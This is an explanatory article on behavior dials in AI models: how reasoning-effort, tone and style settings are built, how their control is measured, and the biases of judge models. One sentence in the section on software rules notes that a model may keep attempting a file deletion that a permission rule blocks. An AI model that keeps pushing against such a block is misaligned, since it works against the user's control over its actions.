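# Do user-adjustable behavior dials in AI models control behavior?

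## What a behavior dial is and how one is built

A behavior dial is a setting with ordered positions, meant to raise or lower one behavior of an AI model. Companies now sell models with dials for how long the model reasons before it answers, how much it writes, how warm it sounds and how much it does without asking. Some dials are menus with three entries, and some take any number between 0 and 1. On a good dial, each higher setting produces more of the named behavior, by roughly the expected amount, and other behaviors stay the same. Testing is needed to show whether real dials do this, and the ways a dial can fail depend a good deal on how it is implemented.

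Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built a prototype that turns a descriptive word in a user's request into a slider. One example asks for a short post announcing a campus sustainability event in an enthusiastic tone. With the slider at 0, the post begins "Join us for Campus Sustainability Day on April 22nd" and lists workshops and activities in a rather flat tone. At 1, an exclamation mark follows the date and the last sentence becomes an invitation, but little else changes. At 3, the post opens with "Get ready to celebrate, connect, and make a difference" and closes with "our love for a greener future" and a more sustainable campus. The date and the workshops stay the same throughout.

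On a dial for enthusiasm, the label is the word "enthusiastic" and the numbers beside it, and the requested level is the position a user picks. The intervention is whatever the software does to the model or its input when the user picks 3 instead of 1. The realized behavior is the behavior measured in the output at a given requested level. Someone who says a dial "works" may mean only that the menu accepted the choice.

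In commercial products, a dial's label doesn't always identify the intervention behind it. The Chinese company DeepSeek accepts seven names for reasoning effort, the setting meant to govern how much a model reasons before and between its actions. According to DeepSeek's *思考模式* (the title means "thinking mode"), the seven names map to three actual levels. "Medium", "high" and "xhigh" all run as high, so switching between them has no effect. In an older English page, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the label "low" ran as low on one model and as high on another. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide to the same kind of setting on the Claude models, describes a milder case. A given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of reasoning as on Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic advises developers to rerun their tests.

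An intervention can also be applied without changing the behavior. Zhang and colleagues tested 35 style attributes at seven levels each and had a judge model (a language model used to score the output of another) rate the texts from 1 to 7. On a perfect slider, each step up would add one point, but the average gain was 0.58. The gain was 0.81 for anger, 0.04 for "agreeable" and −0.08 for "generous", so the writing got no more generous even though the software applied the intervention at every level. The figures for single attributes are rough, because the test covered a wider range of strengths than the finished slider offers and human raters agreed with the judge only moderately.

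### Tokens, probabilities and activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Many current models generate reasoning tokens before the final answer. Because the picking is partly random, a single response at each level of a dial is weak evidence of the dial's effect. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, a guide to a model called Inkling, recommends comparing several responses.

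A model's input normally includes a system prompt, instructions that the developer places before the conversation, often where the user can't see them. The model receives these instructions as tokens, like the rest of its input.

The enthusiasm slider works directly on the next-token probabilities. At each step the software gets two sets of them from the model, one with the instruction to be enthusiastic in the prompt and one without it. For each possible token it then computes

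$$\log p_\lambda = \log p_{\text{without}} + \lambda\,(\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}})$$

where λ is the slider's position, and it rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the instruction has no influence, at 1 it has its ordinary influence, and above 1 the software exaggerates it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "April 22nd" only a full stop or an exclamation mark can follow, and that the exclamation mark has a probability of 20% without the instruction and 40% with it. The formula raises that to 64% at λ = 2 and to 83% at λ = 3.

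A model's layers turn each input token into a long list of numbers, then turn that list into another, layer by layer, until the model outputs probabilities. These lists are called internal activations. The layers' computations depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training sets. In reinforcement learning, one form of training, the model produces answers, a grader (such as a program that checks a sum, or a second model) scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the score depends on a dial's setting, the model can learn to behave differently at different settings.

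### Four constructions

The easiest dial to build is text added to the prompt, which anyone who can message a model can do. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, used phrases such as "a little bit angry" and "very angry". Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, wrote levels from 0 to 4 into their prompts. This method guarantees only that the words are in the input, and they may have little effect. For example, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists a sentence that developers can append to a message to discourage reasoning, "Answer directly without deliberating", but in the company's testing it did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort and above.

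The enthusiasm slider also begins with prompt text. It then applies arithmetic that requires access to the model's token probabilities and control over how the software picks tokens, so Zhang and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-8B, whose weights anyone can download.

Conditioning means training a model to behave differently according to a value placed in its input. Inkling takes an effort value from 0.0 up to, but not including, 1.0, with "low" meaning 0.3 and "high" meaning 0.9. Software writes the number into a system message before the conversation. The text looks the same as in the previous method, but training has tied the number to a learned pattern of behavior, while an ordinary model would have only the everyday meaning of "0.3" to go on. Anthropic's effort value also ends up in the prompt. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models take the effort level from the system message, and OpenAI's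 *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has a section on variable-effort training.

Only someone who can train the model can build a conditioned dial. Users choose among the values offered, and their choice produces only a learned tendency. An effort of 0.0 pushes Inkling toward no reasoning but does not forbid reasoning, and Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". OpenAI is similarly cautious about ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm settings. Its *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT "will try to follow" the chosen style.

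A steering vector is a direction in the space of a model's activations. To make one for luxury, a developer could run the model on text that recommends expensive hotels and on text that recommends hostels, average the activations at one layer for each set, and subtract the hostel average from the hotel average. During generation, software multiplies the vector by a number, the steering strength, and adds the result to the activations at each token. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier system, Steerable Chatbots, with prepared vectors for pairs of opposites such as budget and luxury.

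Editing a model's internal representations requires access to its internals, as Zhou and colleagues point out. The company that runs the model has that access, and so does anyone with a downloaded copy, but an ordinary customer does not. The edit always moves the activations by the chosen amount, but its effect on the text has to be measured. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on graded control of instructions (short for Distilled Instruction-Adherence Levels), warns that a stronger edit does not reliably produce more of the trait and can make the text less fluent.

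The remaining way to build a dial is to leave the model unchanged and put a rule in the software around it. The simplest such rule is a token cutoff. A developer who sends a request to Claude sets a maximum number of output tokens, and generation never goes past it. Another rule is to require a person's approval. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that Claude Code, a coding agent, in its manual mode asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user of the software can set both rules without training the model or seeing its internals.

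These rules give a firm but narrow guarantee. A cutoff limits an answer's length without making it concise, so a long answer breaks off. Anthropic's cap also counts reasoning, so a cap that would suit a short answer may be reached before the answer is complete. Each request in an agent's loop has its own cap, so the total can still grow. Approvals and prohibitions are similar. According to Anthropic, a prompt in Claude Code can shape what the model attempts, while the permission rules decide what the program allows. A rule against deleting files will block the deletion, but the model may keep attempting it.

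A rule can also cover only what a program can detect. A program can easily count tokens or recognize shell commands, but it has no comparable way to detect warmth. A dial for tone therefore has to use a method that guarantees only a change to the model's input or activations.

### Why the middle positions are hard

To build an on/off switch, a developer needs examples with the trait and examples without it, which is all that most datasets contain. *DIAL* gives this as a reason why steering methods do poorly at graded control. Developers fit these methods to responses that either follow an instruction or do not, and nothing in the data marks a halfway point. For example, fitting a steering vector to formal and casual letters gives a direction between the two styles, but it does not determine how far along that direction a somewhat formal letter lies, or whether a letter written at half strength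 will be somewhat formal throughout or formal in one paragraph and casual in the next.

Prompt text has a similar problem, since an instruction such as "Keep it short" doesn't specify how short. *DIAL* illustrates this with a user who asks how vaccines work, adds that instruction, and gets the answer "Immune training," when a full sentence would have been short enough.

One solution is to train on graded examples. SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues published in 2023, took numerical values for qualities of a response as part of its input, a technique called attribute conditioning. Labroo and colleagues count SteerLM among the methods that allowed smooth control along one dimension. Commercial products have since adopted conditioning, mainly for reasoning effort. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka counts three model sizes in the GPT-5.6 family, each with roughly five or six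 effort settings.

*DIAL* covers intermediate strengths without requiring anyone to write half-enthusiastic examples. It uses the same with-and-without arithmetic as the enthusiasm slider, at strengths from 0.5 to 2, to produce a target set of probabilities for each strength. It then trains a small add-on that edits the model's activations so that its probabilities match those targets. The finished dial doesn't need to run the model twice for every token. On one serving system, running the model twice cut throughput to between 41% and 86% of normal, depending on how many requests ran at once, while the add-on kept it at 96% or better. As the requested level rose from 0.5 to 2, judge models' scores for how strongly the text expressed a chosen concept rose steadily from 0.20 to 1.42, out of a maximum of 2.

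That is good evidence that the order is right. The amounts are less certain. A level of 1.5 means one and a half times the usual shift in log-probabilities, but there is no particular reason to expect a reader to find the result one and a half times as enthusiastic.

The middle positions are harder to score, too. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of language models that fill in text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right, compares a judge model with human raters on a five-point fluency scale. The two agreed 73% of the time, and most disagreements were in the middle of the scale. Fluency differs from warmth or formality, but the middle of those scales is probably no easier to judge.

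## How to test whether a dial works

A formality slider in an email assistant, for example, may make emails more formal as the user raises it, but still change formality by more or less than expected, fail on some kinds of email, or make emails longer. A tester needs to measure each of these separately.

The numbers in this table are invented. The slider has five positions, a judge model scores formality from 0 to 100, and each measured score is an average over many emails.

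| Requested level | Measured score | Change from the level below | Distance from the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | 10 |
| 25 | 12 | +2 | 13 |
| 50 | 48 | +36 | 2 |
| 75 | 47 | −1 | 28 |
| 100 | 90 | +43 | 10 |

### Order

At a minimum, a higher dial setting should produce more of the behavior. One way to measure this is the share of steps between adjacent settings where the behavior increases. In the table, it increases in three of the four steps, so the share is 75%. A dial with no effect would get about 50% by chance.

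Another common measure is the Spearman rank correlation. The tester ranks the levels and the scores from lowest to highest and, if there are no ties, computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of levels and dᵢ is the gap between the two ranks of level i. Perfect order gives 1 and fully reversed order gives −1. The scores in the table have ranks 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. Two levels are one rank out of place, so the squared gaps add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

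The slider scores 0.9 despite obvious faults. Going from 0 to 25 does almost nothing, and going from 50 to 75 makes the emails slightly less formal. Spearman ignores the size of each step, so it can't detect how little the first step does. With five levels and no ties, 0.9 is the highest score a dial can get if its order contains any mistake. Real tests have the same problem. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, asked the model Claude Haiku to increase the time allotted to a task, using ten words from "slightly" to "drastically". The correlation was 0.845, even though the four weakest words typically gave the same number and "moderately" gave a lower one.

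Requiring a dial to be monotonic (the measured behavior never moves the wrong way as the setting rises) is a weak test, because a dial that does nothing passes. In *MindBridge* (2026), a paper on a tool for cognitive monitoring, a model scored material from 20 simulated speakers at four programmed levels of communication difficulty. For 19 of the 20, the scores never fell as the level rose. But the model gave all four levels different scores for only half of the speakers when it worked from text, and for none of them when the input included speech. Direct measures such as the amount of silence did change as programmed, so the material differed between levels even where the model's scores did not. A tester should therefore count ties separately from rises and falls.

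Some measures of order use individual responses instead of one average per level. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models put risks into words, uses a modified Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which counts how often a value from a higher level exceeds a value from a lower one, across every pair of levels. The paper reports the result as a calibration score, but the test measures only the order of the values, not the size of the differences between them.

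### Amount and reachable range

To check amounts, the tester needs a stated scale. A menu with the entries "low", "medium" and "high" makes no promise about how much medium is, so only its order can fail. The formality slider uses the same 0 to 100 scale as the judge, which makes a stricter measure possible. Targeting error is the average distance between the requested level rᵢ and the measured score sᵢ:

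$$\text{targeting error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i - r_i|$$

The targeting error for the table is (10 + 13 + 2 + 28 + 10)/5 = 12.6 points. A slider with scores of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 would have a perfect Spearman correlation of 1 because the scores are in the right order, but its targeting error would be 42 points.

Another measure of amount is the average gain in the judge's score per requested point, which Zhang and colleagues reported for their sliders. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores, and ideally it is 1. The table's slope is 0.78. A slope is easy to interpret but misses a constant error. If every email came out 20 points too formal, the slope would still be 1, but the targeting error would be 20.

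The measured scores for the slider in the table also run only from 10 to 90, so no position gives a 0 or a 100. This reachable range belongs next to the targeting error in any report, because a dial can look very accurate when the hard requests are left out. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied steering a model to a requested strength of traits such as flattery, with 28 requests for each of three models. Between 14 and 22 of the 28 were reachable, depending on the model, and the targeting errors cover only those.

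The top of the range may not be usable, either, because strong steering can garble the text. Jin and colleagues had a judge model score each response's coherence (how intelligible it is) from 0 to 100. When they looked for the strongest expression a method could give, they counted only settings with an average coherence of at least 75. Higher settings can also be useless because the effect has stopped growing. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened at a strength of about 3.33 with their method, so they ended the slider at 3.

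### Side effects and interference between dials

Targeting error measures only the behavior named on the dial's label. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured several qualities of a text together, treating each as one axis of a space, scaled from 0 to 1. A text is a point in that space, and a request to rewrite it is an arrow from the starting point z₀ to a target z*. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the model's rewrite, ẑ, and the target.

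They then split the error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. If u is an arrow of length 1 pointing from z₀ to z*, and e = z* − ẑ is the remaining gap, then

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e\cdot u|}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e-(e\cdot u)\,u\rVert}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert}$$

Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a fraction of the change the user requested. Orthogonality is the sideways error as a fraction of the distance the text actually moved. It is 0 if the text moved only along the requested direction and 1 if all the movement was sideways. Because the denominators differ, the two figures can't be added to get a total error.

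In an invented example, a text scores 0.3 for both reading difficulty and length, and the user wants to raise difficulty to 0.8 without changing length. The rewrite scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.7 for length. Difficulty is 0.2 too low and length is 0.4 too high, so the steering error is √(0.2² + 0.4²), or about 0.45. Miscalibration is the shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change, or 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Orthogonality is the unwanted change in length divided by the total change, which is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so it equals 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Someone who measured only difficulty would report that the dial delivers 60% of the requested change and miss that the text also became much longer.

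Chang and colleagues use orthogonality to measure side effects, and they found large ones in every model family they tested. But the measure also picks up cases where the model changes only the requested qualities, in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for 0.3 more difficulty and 0.4 more length, and gets 0.5 more difficulty and no extra length, the steering error, miscalibration and orthogonality are exactly the same as before, although no quality changed that the user wanted to keep. In their main test, the researchers request changes in three of four qualities at once, so their figures can include both kinds of error. Requesting one change at a time would separate them.

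Orthogonality can also mislead when a dial hardly works. If a rewrite moves the text by only 0.02, all of it perpendicular to the requested change, its orthogonality is 1, the worst possible value, even though nobody would notice the difference. If the text does not move, the formula divides zero by zero. Testers should therefore report the raw distances beside the ratios. No formula can detect a side effect on a quality that the tester did not measure, so someone testing a warmth dial would probably want to score factual accuracy as well as length and formality.

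Products often have several dials, and a dial that works alone may stop working when a user sets another. Labroo and colleagues tested this by writing numbered levels into prompts. They swept one concept through its levels under three conditions: with a second concept left out of the prompt, with the second concept held at each of its levels in turn, and with its level drawn at random for every response. For each condition, they computed the Spearman correlation between the requested levels of the swept concept and the judged order of the responses. If the dials are independent, the correlation should stay about the same across conditions. It often fell, for instance when a prompt set both humor and persuasiveness.

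Testing for interference differs from testing for a side effect. Interference means that the humor dial controls humor less well at some settings of the persuasiveness dial. A humor dial that also makes texts longer has a side effect, even if its control over humor is unaffected.

### Averages, single inputs and luck

A dial can raise the average score while lowering the score for many inputs. Suppose one step of the formality slider makes six emails 20 points more formal and four emails 10 points less formal. The average rises by 8 points, which suggests that the slider works, but it had the opposite of the intended effect on four of the ten emails.

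Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, show how much a summary can hide. They had models answer 98 scientific questions at five levels of complexity, and they measured jargon as the percentage of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words. With GPT-5.1, jargon rose at the four successive steps for 95%, 54%, 55% and 28% of the questions. The average of those figures is 58%, which suggests a dial that is mediocre but mostly right. Yet jargon rose at all four steps for only 5% of the questions. (Panigrahi and August describe a score of 51% on this stricter measure, for another quality, as close to chance. That looks like a mistake, since five answers in random order would line up only once in 120 tries.)

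Researchers who work with steering vectors have a name for inputs that go the wrong way. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) calls the effect anti-steerability. A later study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), measures it as the fraction of inputs on which

$$m_{\text{steered}}(x) - m(x) < 0$$

where m(x) is how strongly the model leans toward the answer that shows the trait on input x. The study reports this fraction separately from the average effect, and with good reason. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering raised the average, while between 29% and 43% of all samples moved in the opposite direction.

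Even if every input gets more formal at each step, the same setting can produce very different amounts of formality for different inputs. An average score of 48 could come from emails that all score near 48, or from half near 20 and half near 76. Zhou and colleagues measured this variation by taking the standard deviation of scores across questions at each level, then averaging over the levels. Jin and colleagues state that their requests are for an average, which single answers can miss.

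Luck can cause the opposite problem, making a working dial look broken. Suppose two neighboring levels have true averages of 47 and 49, and single scores scatter around them in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. With one response at each level, the scores will be in the wrong order 44% of the time. With 30 responses at each level, the averages will be in the wrong order 22% of the time, and with 100 responses, 8% of the time. The drop from 48 to 47 in the invented table could easily be due to chance. Such reversals will be more common in dials with many closely spaced levels than in dials with three levels.

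Some reversals aren't due to chance. GPT-5.1's last step raised jargon for only 27 of the 98 questions. If each question had been a coin flip, a result that low would occur less than once in 10,000 tries, so the top setting did tend to reduce jargon. The steering studies measure how strongly the model favors each answer before the software picks any tokens, so random token choice can't explain their reversals.

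### Running the test

The tester should fix the scale before looking at the dial's results. Chang and colleagues based theirs on 8,303 existing texts, such as news articles and novels, and set 0 and 1 so that the middle 95% of those texts filled the scale. Zhou and colleagues chose the lowest and highest targets for each quality before evaluating anything, and spaced the other targets evenly between them. If a tester instead set 0 and 100 to the results at the dial's lowest and highest positions, the nearly flat slider with scores of 10 to 14 would score 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and its targeting error would drop from 42 to zero.

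Words used to request a change also need fixed meanings. Chang and colleagues used "slightly" in their prompts for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. They sorted both requests and results into the same bands before computing errors. Otherwise, a model could lose points for failing to guess the number behind a word.

Next, the tester runs every level on the same inputs. Some emails are more formal than others whatever the setting, and comparing the levels on each email removes that difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains the gain by splitting the variation in scores into two parts:

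$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}(s\mid x)]}_{\text{between runs on one input}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x(\mathbb{E}[s\mid x])}_{\text{between inputs}}$$

Paired comparison can greatly reduce the variation that comes from differences between inputs. When variation between runs is small, a paired test can detect effects several times smaller than an unpaired test can. The inputs should still cover different situations. Tabach varied the starting allocation and found that the choice of word mattered a lot when the allocation was low and hardly at all when it was high. This difference did not show in the single overall figure.

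Running each prompt several times accounts for variation between runs. Tabach ran each prompt 30 times, every time in a fresh session, but warns that the study's significance figures are too optimistic because 30 runs of one prompt are not 30 independent pieces of evidence about a dial. Jin and colleagues generated ten responses per question and based their margins of error on the questions. They drew a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recomputed the result, and repeated this 2,000 times. The spread of those results shows how much the finding depends on which questions were in the test, but not how much it depends on the judge.

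Repeating a prompt also can't reveal a consistent error, because a dial could produce the same wrong amount every time. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* gives each model the same prompt ten times and scores how often it chooses the same word, separately from whether its words are in the right order.

A test needs to compare the dial's levels with at least two other runs. The first has no setting at all. In Tabach's experiment, the four weakest intensity words all typically produced an allocation of 50%. That might be how the model reads "slightly", or it might be what the model does with any request for an increase. Tabach didn't include a prompt without an intensity word, and says the results can't settle the question. The second run requests an exact number. When Tabach asked for specific allocations, the model reproduced them exactly, so the software was passing numbers through correctly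 and the odd results came from how the model handled the words. The same check would work for word count or a spending limit, but not for warmth, which has no exact number to request.

A test should also require a more elaborate dial to outperform a simple one. Zhang and colleagues compared their slider with a line in the prompt such as "formality: 2/7", which takes almost no effort to write.

If the measured amounts are wrong but the order is mostly right, the tester can correct the scale. Jin and colleagues do this with isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never goes down. In the invented table, this replaces the scores of 48 and 47 with 47.5 for both. The tester then uses the curve to find the slider position for each requested score. If the slider accepts positions between the marked ones, a request for 75 needs a position of about 91, where a straight line between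 47.5 and 90 reaches 75, and a request for 25 needs a position of about 34. The slider can't produce scores of 0 or 100, and the tester should say so before the next stage instead of dropping those requests when they fail.

The next stage needs new emails, since the corrected slider would look accurate on the emails used to fit the curve partly because the curve matches their peculiarities. Jin and colleagues split 20 questions per trait into ten for fitting the curve and ten for testing it. They also remeasure the curve whenever they retrain the part of the system that does the steering, because the same slider positions may then produce different amounts of the trait.

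### Faults of judge models

Chang and colleagues used fixed formulas for their main measures, such as word count and a reading grade based on sentence length and syllables, instead of judge models. A formula gives the same text the same score every time, so any error in the results comes from the model under test. Warmth and humor can't be measured this way, so tests of those dials usually depend on a judge model.

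A judge can rank a whole set of responses in one request, but the order in which it sees them can bias the ranking. Labroo and colleagues gave judges five responses in random order. An unbiased judge would rank the first response it saw last 20% of the time. One judge did so 72.5% of the time in one condition and only 4% in another, so the bias was large and hard to predict. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, studied models that rank items for recommendations and found that input order can change which of two items ranks higher. Balancing how often each position benefits did not necessarily make the preferences stable.

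Comparing two responses at a time has a position bias as well, but the tester can catch it by asking twice. Labroo and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and compute

$$s_{ij} = \frac{J_{ij} + (1 - J_{ji})}{2}$$

where Jᵢⱼ is the verdict when response i comes first and Jⱼᵢ is the verdict when response j comes first. A verdict is 1 if the judge picks the response it sees first, 0 if it picks the other, and 0.5 for a tie. If the judge picks response i both times, s is 1. If it always picks whichever response comes first, s is ½(1 + 1 − 1) = 0.5. The bias then shows up as a tie, whereas in a single comparison it would have looked like a real difference. Adding up each response's scores gives the order for that input, and the Spearman correlation follows from that. Labroo and colleagues compute it for each input separately before averaging, so they can also see how many inputs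 went wrong.

Five levels make ten pairs, so asking the judge to compare each pair in both orders takes 20 requests per input instead of one. The extra requests are especially worthwhile for neighboring levels. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. Neighboring levels of a dial are likely to be close in the trait under test. If position bias is also strongest when responses are close in a trait, the judge is least reliable on the comparisons that matter most to the test.

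Order can also bias judge models that score one response at a time. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges tend to pick scores at particular places in the list of options. When one prompt asks for scores on several qualities, the order of the qualities also changes the scores. A tester who asks for warmth, length and accuracy in one prompt could therefore mistake an effect of the order for a side effect of the dial. For most of the models tested, randomly reordering the options a few times reduced the error from their order.

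Changing the order doesn't correct a judge's other biases. A second paper named *DIAL*, which is about judges and unrelated to the training method of the same name, lists two more, toward long answers and toward the judge's own writing. Length bias is a particular problem for testing dials because if a higher warmth setting also makes replies longer, a judge that favors length may report more warmth than a person would notice.

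So the tester has to compare the judge with people, and the method matters. Labroo and colleagues showed three people six of the judge's rankings each and asked whether they agreed. They agreed with 14 of the 18. This is a weak check, because they saw the judge's answer before giving their own. The moderate agreement in Zhang and colleagues' test was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was based on 126 outputs that three of the researchers each rated with the labels removed.

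Zhou and colleagues ran a more relevant test for dials, checking whether the gap between two texts' ratings predicts how often people pick the higher-rated one. They had a language model compare texts in pairs and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a text rated 100 points higher should win 64% of the time. On their anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" falls in a group with an average rating of 860, and "I won't tolerate this madness!" in a group averaging 2134. They then asked people to choose between texts at different rating gaps. When GPT-4 was the judge, people picked the higher-rated text about as often as the ratings predicted, at both small and large gaps. The match was worse with GPT-3.5, a weaker model.

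## Reasoning effort and the length of reasoning

A program can count reasoning tokens, so a test of reasoning effort doesn't need a judge model. However, some published counts include the final answer as well as the reasoning. Models also split text into tokens differently, so comparing two settings of one model is safer than comparing two models.

A developer who pays for the tokens, or whose users are waiting for an answer, will want to know the order of the levels and roughly how much more reasoning each one produces than the level below it.

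### How a model learns an effort setting

A number in the prompt may have no effect until training teaches the model what it means. In *e1*, Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) added lines such as "Let's spend 50% effort" to mathematics problems. Early in training, their models' reasoning was about the same length whatever the percentage.

Raschka describes two ways to teach a model to match the length of its responses to an effort label. A developer can fine-tune the model on examples that pair each label with responses of the desired length. NVIDIA introduced the medium-effort mode of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model this way, using responses that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had generated at medium effort. Alternatively, the developer can use reinforcement learning and penalize the model for every token, with a larger penalty at low effort than at high effort. Raschka suspects that OpenAI combined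 the two methods for gpt-oss and GPT-5.6, but OpenAI hasn't published the details.

DeepSeek has published its formula for a model that it put into service in September 2026. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), software writes an effort value b, from 1 to 100, into the system prompt. During training, the model produces several responses to each problem at each of a limited set of effort levels. Every response then loses part of its score for length:

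$$r^{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\} \qquad\qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a fixed reference length, and C_max is the largest possible deduction. The factor k(b) sets how heavily reasoning is penalized. It equals k₀ at b_min, the lowest effort level in training, and falls to about 37% of its previous value with each additional τ points of effort.

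Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer earns 1 point, the reference length is 10,000 tokens, the length penalty at effort 25 is 0.5 points per 10,000 tokens, and τ is 25. An extra 4,000 tokens of reasoning then reduces the score by 0.2 points at effort 25 but only 0.01 at effort 100. If those tokens raise the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points, they add 0.05 points on average, so they are worth generating at effort 100 but not at effort 25.

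The training procedure compares each response only with other responses to the same problem at the same effort level. If it compared across levels, low-effort responses would tend to score poorly just because each token they use is penalized more.

### Why equal steps should add equal amounts of reasoning

DeepSeek's researchers chose an exponentially falling price because, under a simple model of reasoning, it makes length rise in a straight line. Let p_x(ℓ) be the chance of solving problem x after ℓ reasoning tokens. The preferred length, ℓ*, is the one at which this chance minus the charge for length is highest. At that point, one more token raises the chance by exactly what the token costs:

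$$p_x'(\ell^*) = \frac{k(b)}{L_{\text{norm}}}$$

The researchers then assume that the benefit of an additional token also falls exponentially as the reasoning gets longer:

$$p_x'(\ell) \approx a_x\, e^{-\ell/s_x}$$

In this formula, a_x sets how useful reasoning is at the start, and s_x is the number of tokens over which the benefit falls to about 37%. Putting both exponentials into the first equation and taking logarithms gives

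$$\ell^* \approx s_x \ln\!\left(\frac{a_x L_{\text{norm}}}{k_0}\right) + \frac{s_x}{\tau}\,(b - b_{\min})$$

The first term is fixed for a given problem, and the second grows in proportion to effort. For example, suppose s_x is 2,000 tokens. Raising effort by τ points cuts the penalty per token to 37% of its previous value, and the model reasons for another 2,000 tokens before the benefit of the next token falls by the same factor. Another τ points add another 2,000 tokens. If the penalty instead fell in equal steps, from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the three steps would add about 580, 810 and 1,390 tokens, so the dial would be much more sensitive at the top than at the bottom.

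The slope of the line, s_x/τ, depends on the problem. Length rises faster with effort on problems where extra reasoning stays useful for longer, so even in theory, one more point of effort doesn't add the same number of tokens on every problem.

The report calls the derivation a local approximation and says that measured averages don't have to be linear, or even monotonic. It gives several reasons:

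- The effort line in the prompt may change how the model approaches a problem, as well as when it stops.
- Generation is partly random, and agents take different numbers of turns to finish a task.
- Adjusting scores within each group changes how strongly training pushes at each level.
- The formula stops applying once a response reaches the largest deduction. Further tokens are then free, and the charge no longer gives the model any reason to stop.

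The straight line also depends on benefits falling exponentially. If they fall in another way, the same prices will produce a curve.

### DeepSeek's measurements

DeepSeek tested the finished model at effort values from 25 to 100 on eight benchmarks covering competition mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and code. The average response became 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on all eight. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, it grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. On MathArena Apex 2025, which is much harder, it grew from 29,100 to 86,100. These figures count all output tokens, but at such lengths most of the increase is probably reasoning.

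An extra point of effort therefore added about 91 tokens on AIME and 760 on Apex. The ratios were closer, at 2.5 and 3.0. On every benchmark, effort 100 used well under four times as many tokens as effort 25, so token use isn't proportional to the effort number.

The report concludes that developers can estimate in advance how much computing any level will use. That seems fair for averages, if developers have measured one level on their own kind of task. On every benchmark in the test, multiplying the average length at effort 25 by 2.5 gives a figure within about 25% of the average at effort 100. Without that first measurement, an estimate could be badly wrong, since the average lengths for the two mathematics sets differed more than sixfold at effort 25.

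How much a higher effort setting lengthens output also depends on the scaffold, the program that lets a model run commands and edit files. DeepSeek ran two coding benchmarks with three scaffolds, and average output rose with every increase in effort in all six combinations. On one of the benchmarks, though, raising the same model's effort setting added comparatively few tokens in Claude Code and many more in DeepSeek's own minimal scaffold. A developer who measures the dial's effect in one scaffold would have to measure it again after switching to another.

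DeepSeek's public service offers only three settings on the scale, low (50), high (75) and max (100). Anyone who downloads the model can enter other numbers, including values that DeepSeek didn't use in training. According to the report, these values produce intermediate amounts of reasoning.

### Inkling's uneven scale

Thinking Machines, which released Inkling in July 2026, gives names to six points on the model's scale from 0 to 1:

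| Name | Effort value | Step from the previous name |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | |
| minimal | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| low | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| medium | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| high (default) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| xhigh | 0.99 | 0.09 |

A menu would show these six names evenly spaced, but the step from low to medium is 30 times the step from none to minimal. The company presumably chose the values because reasoning changes quickly near both ends of the scale. The names also aren't standard. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, a guide to running the model with a popular library, lists a seventh option, "max". Thinking Machines warns that the names may stand for different numbers in services that accept OpenAI's or Anthropic's request formats, so a developer who needs repeatable results should send the number.

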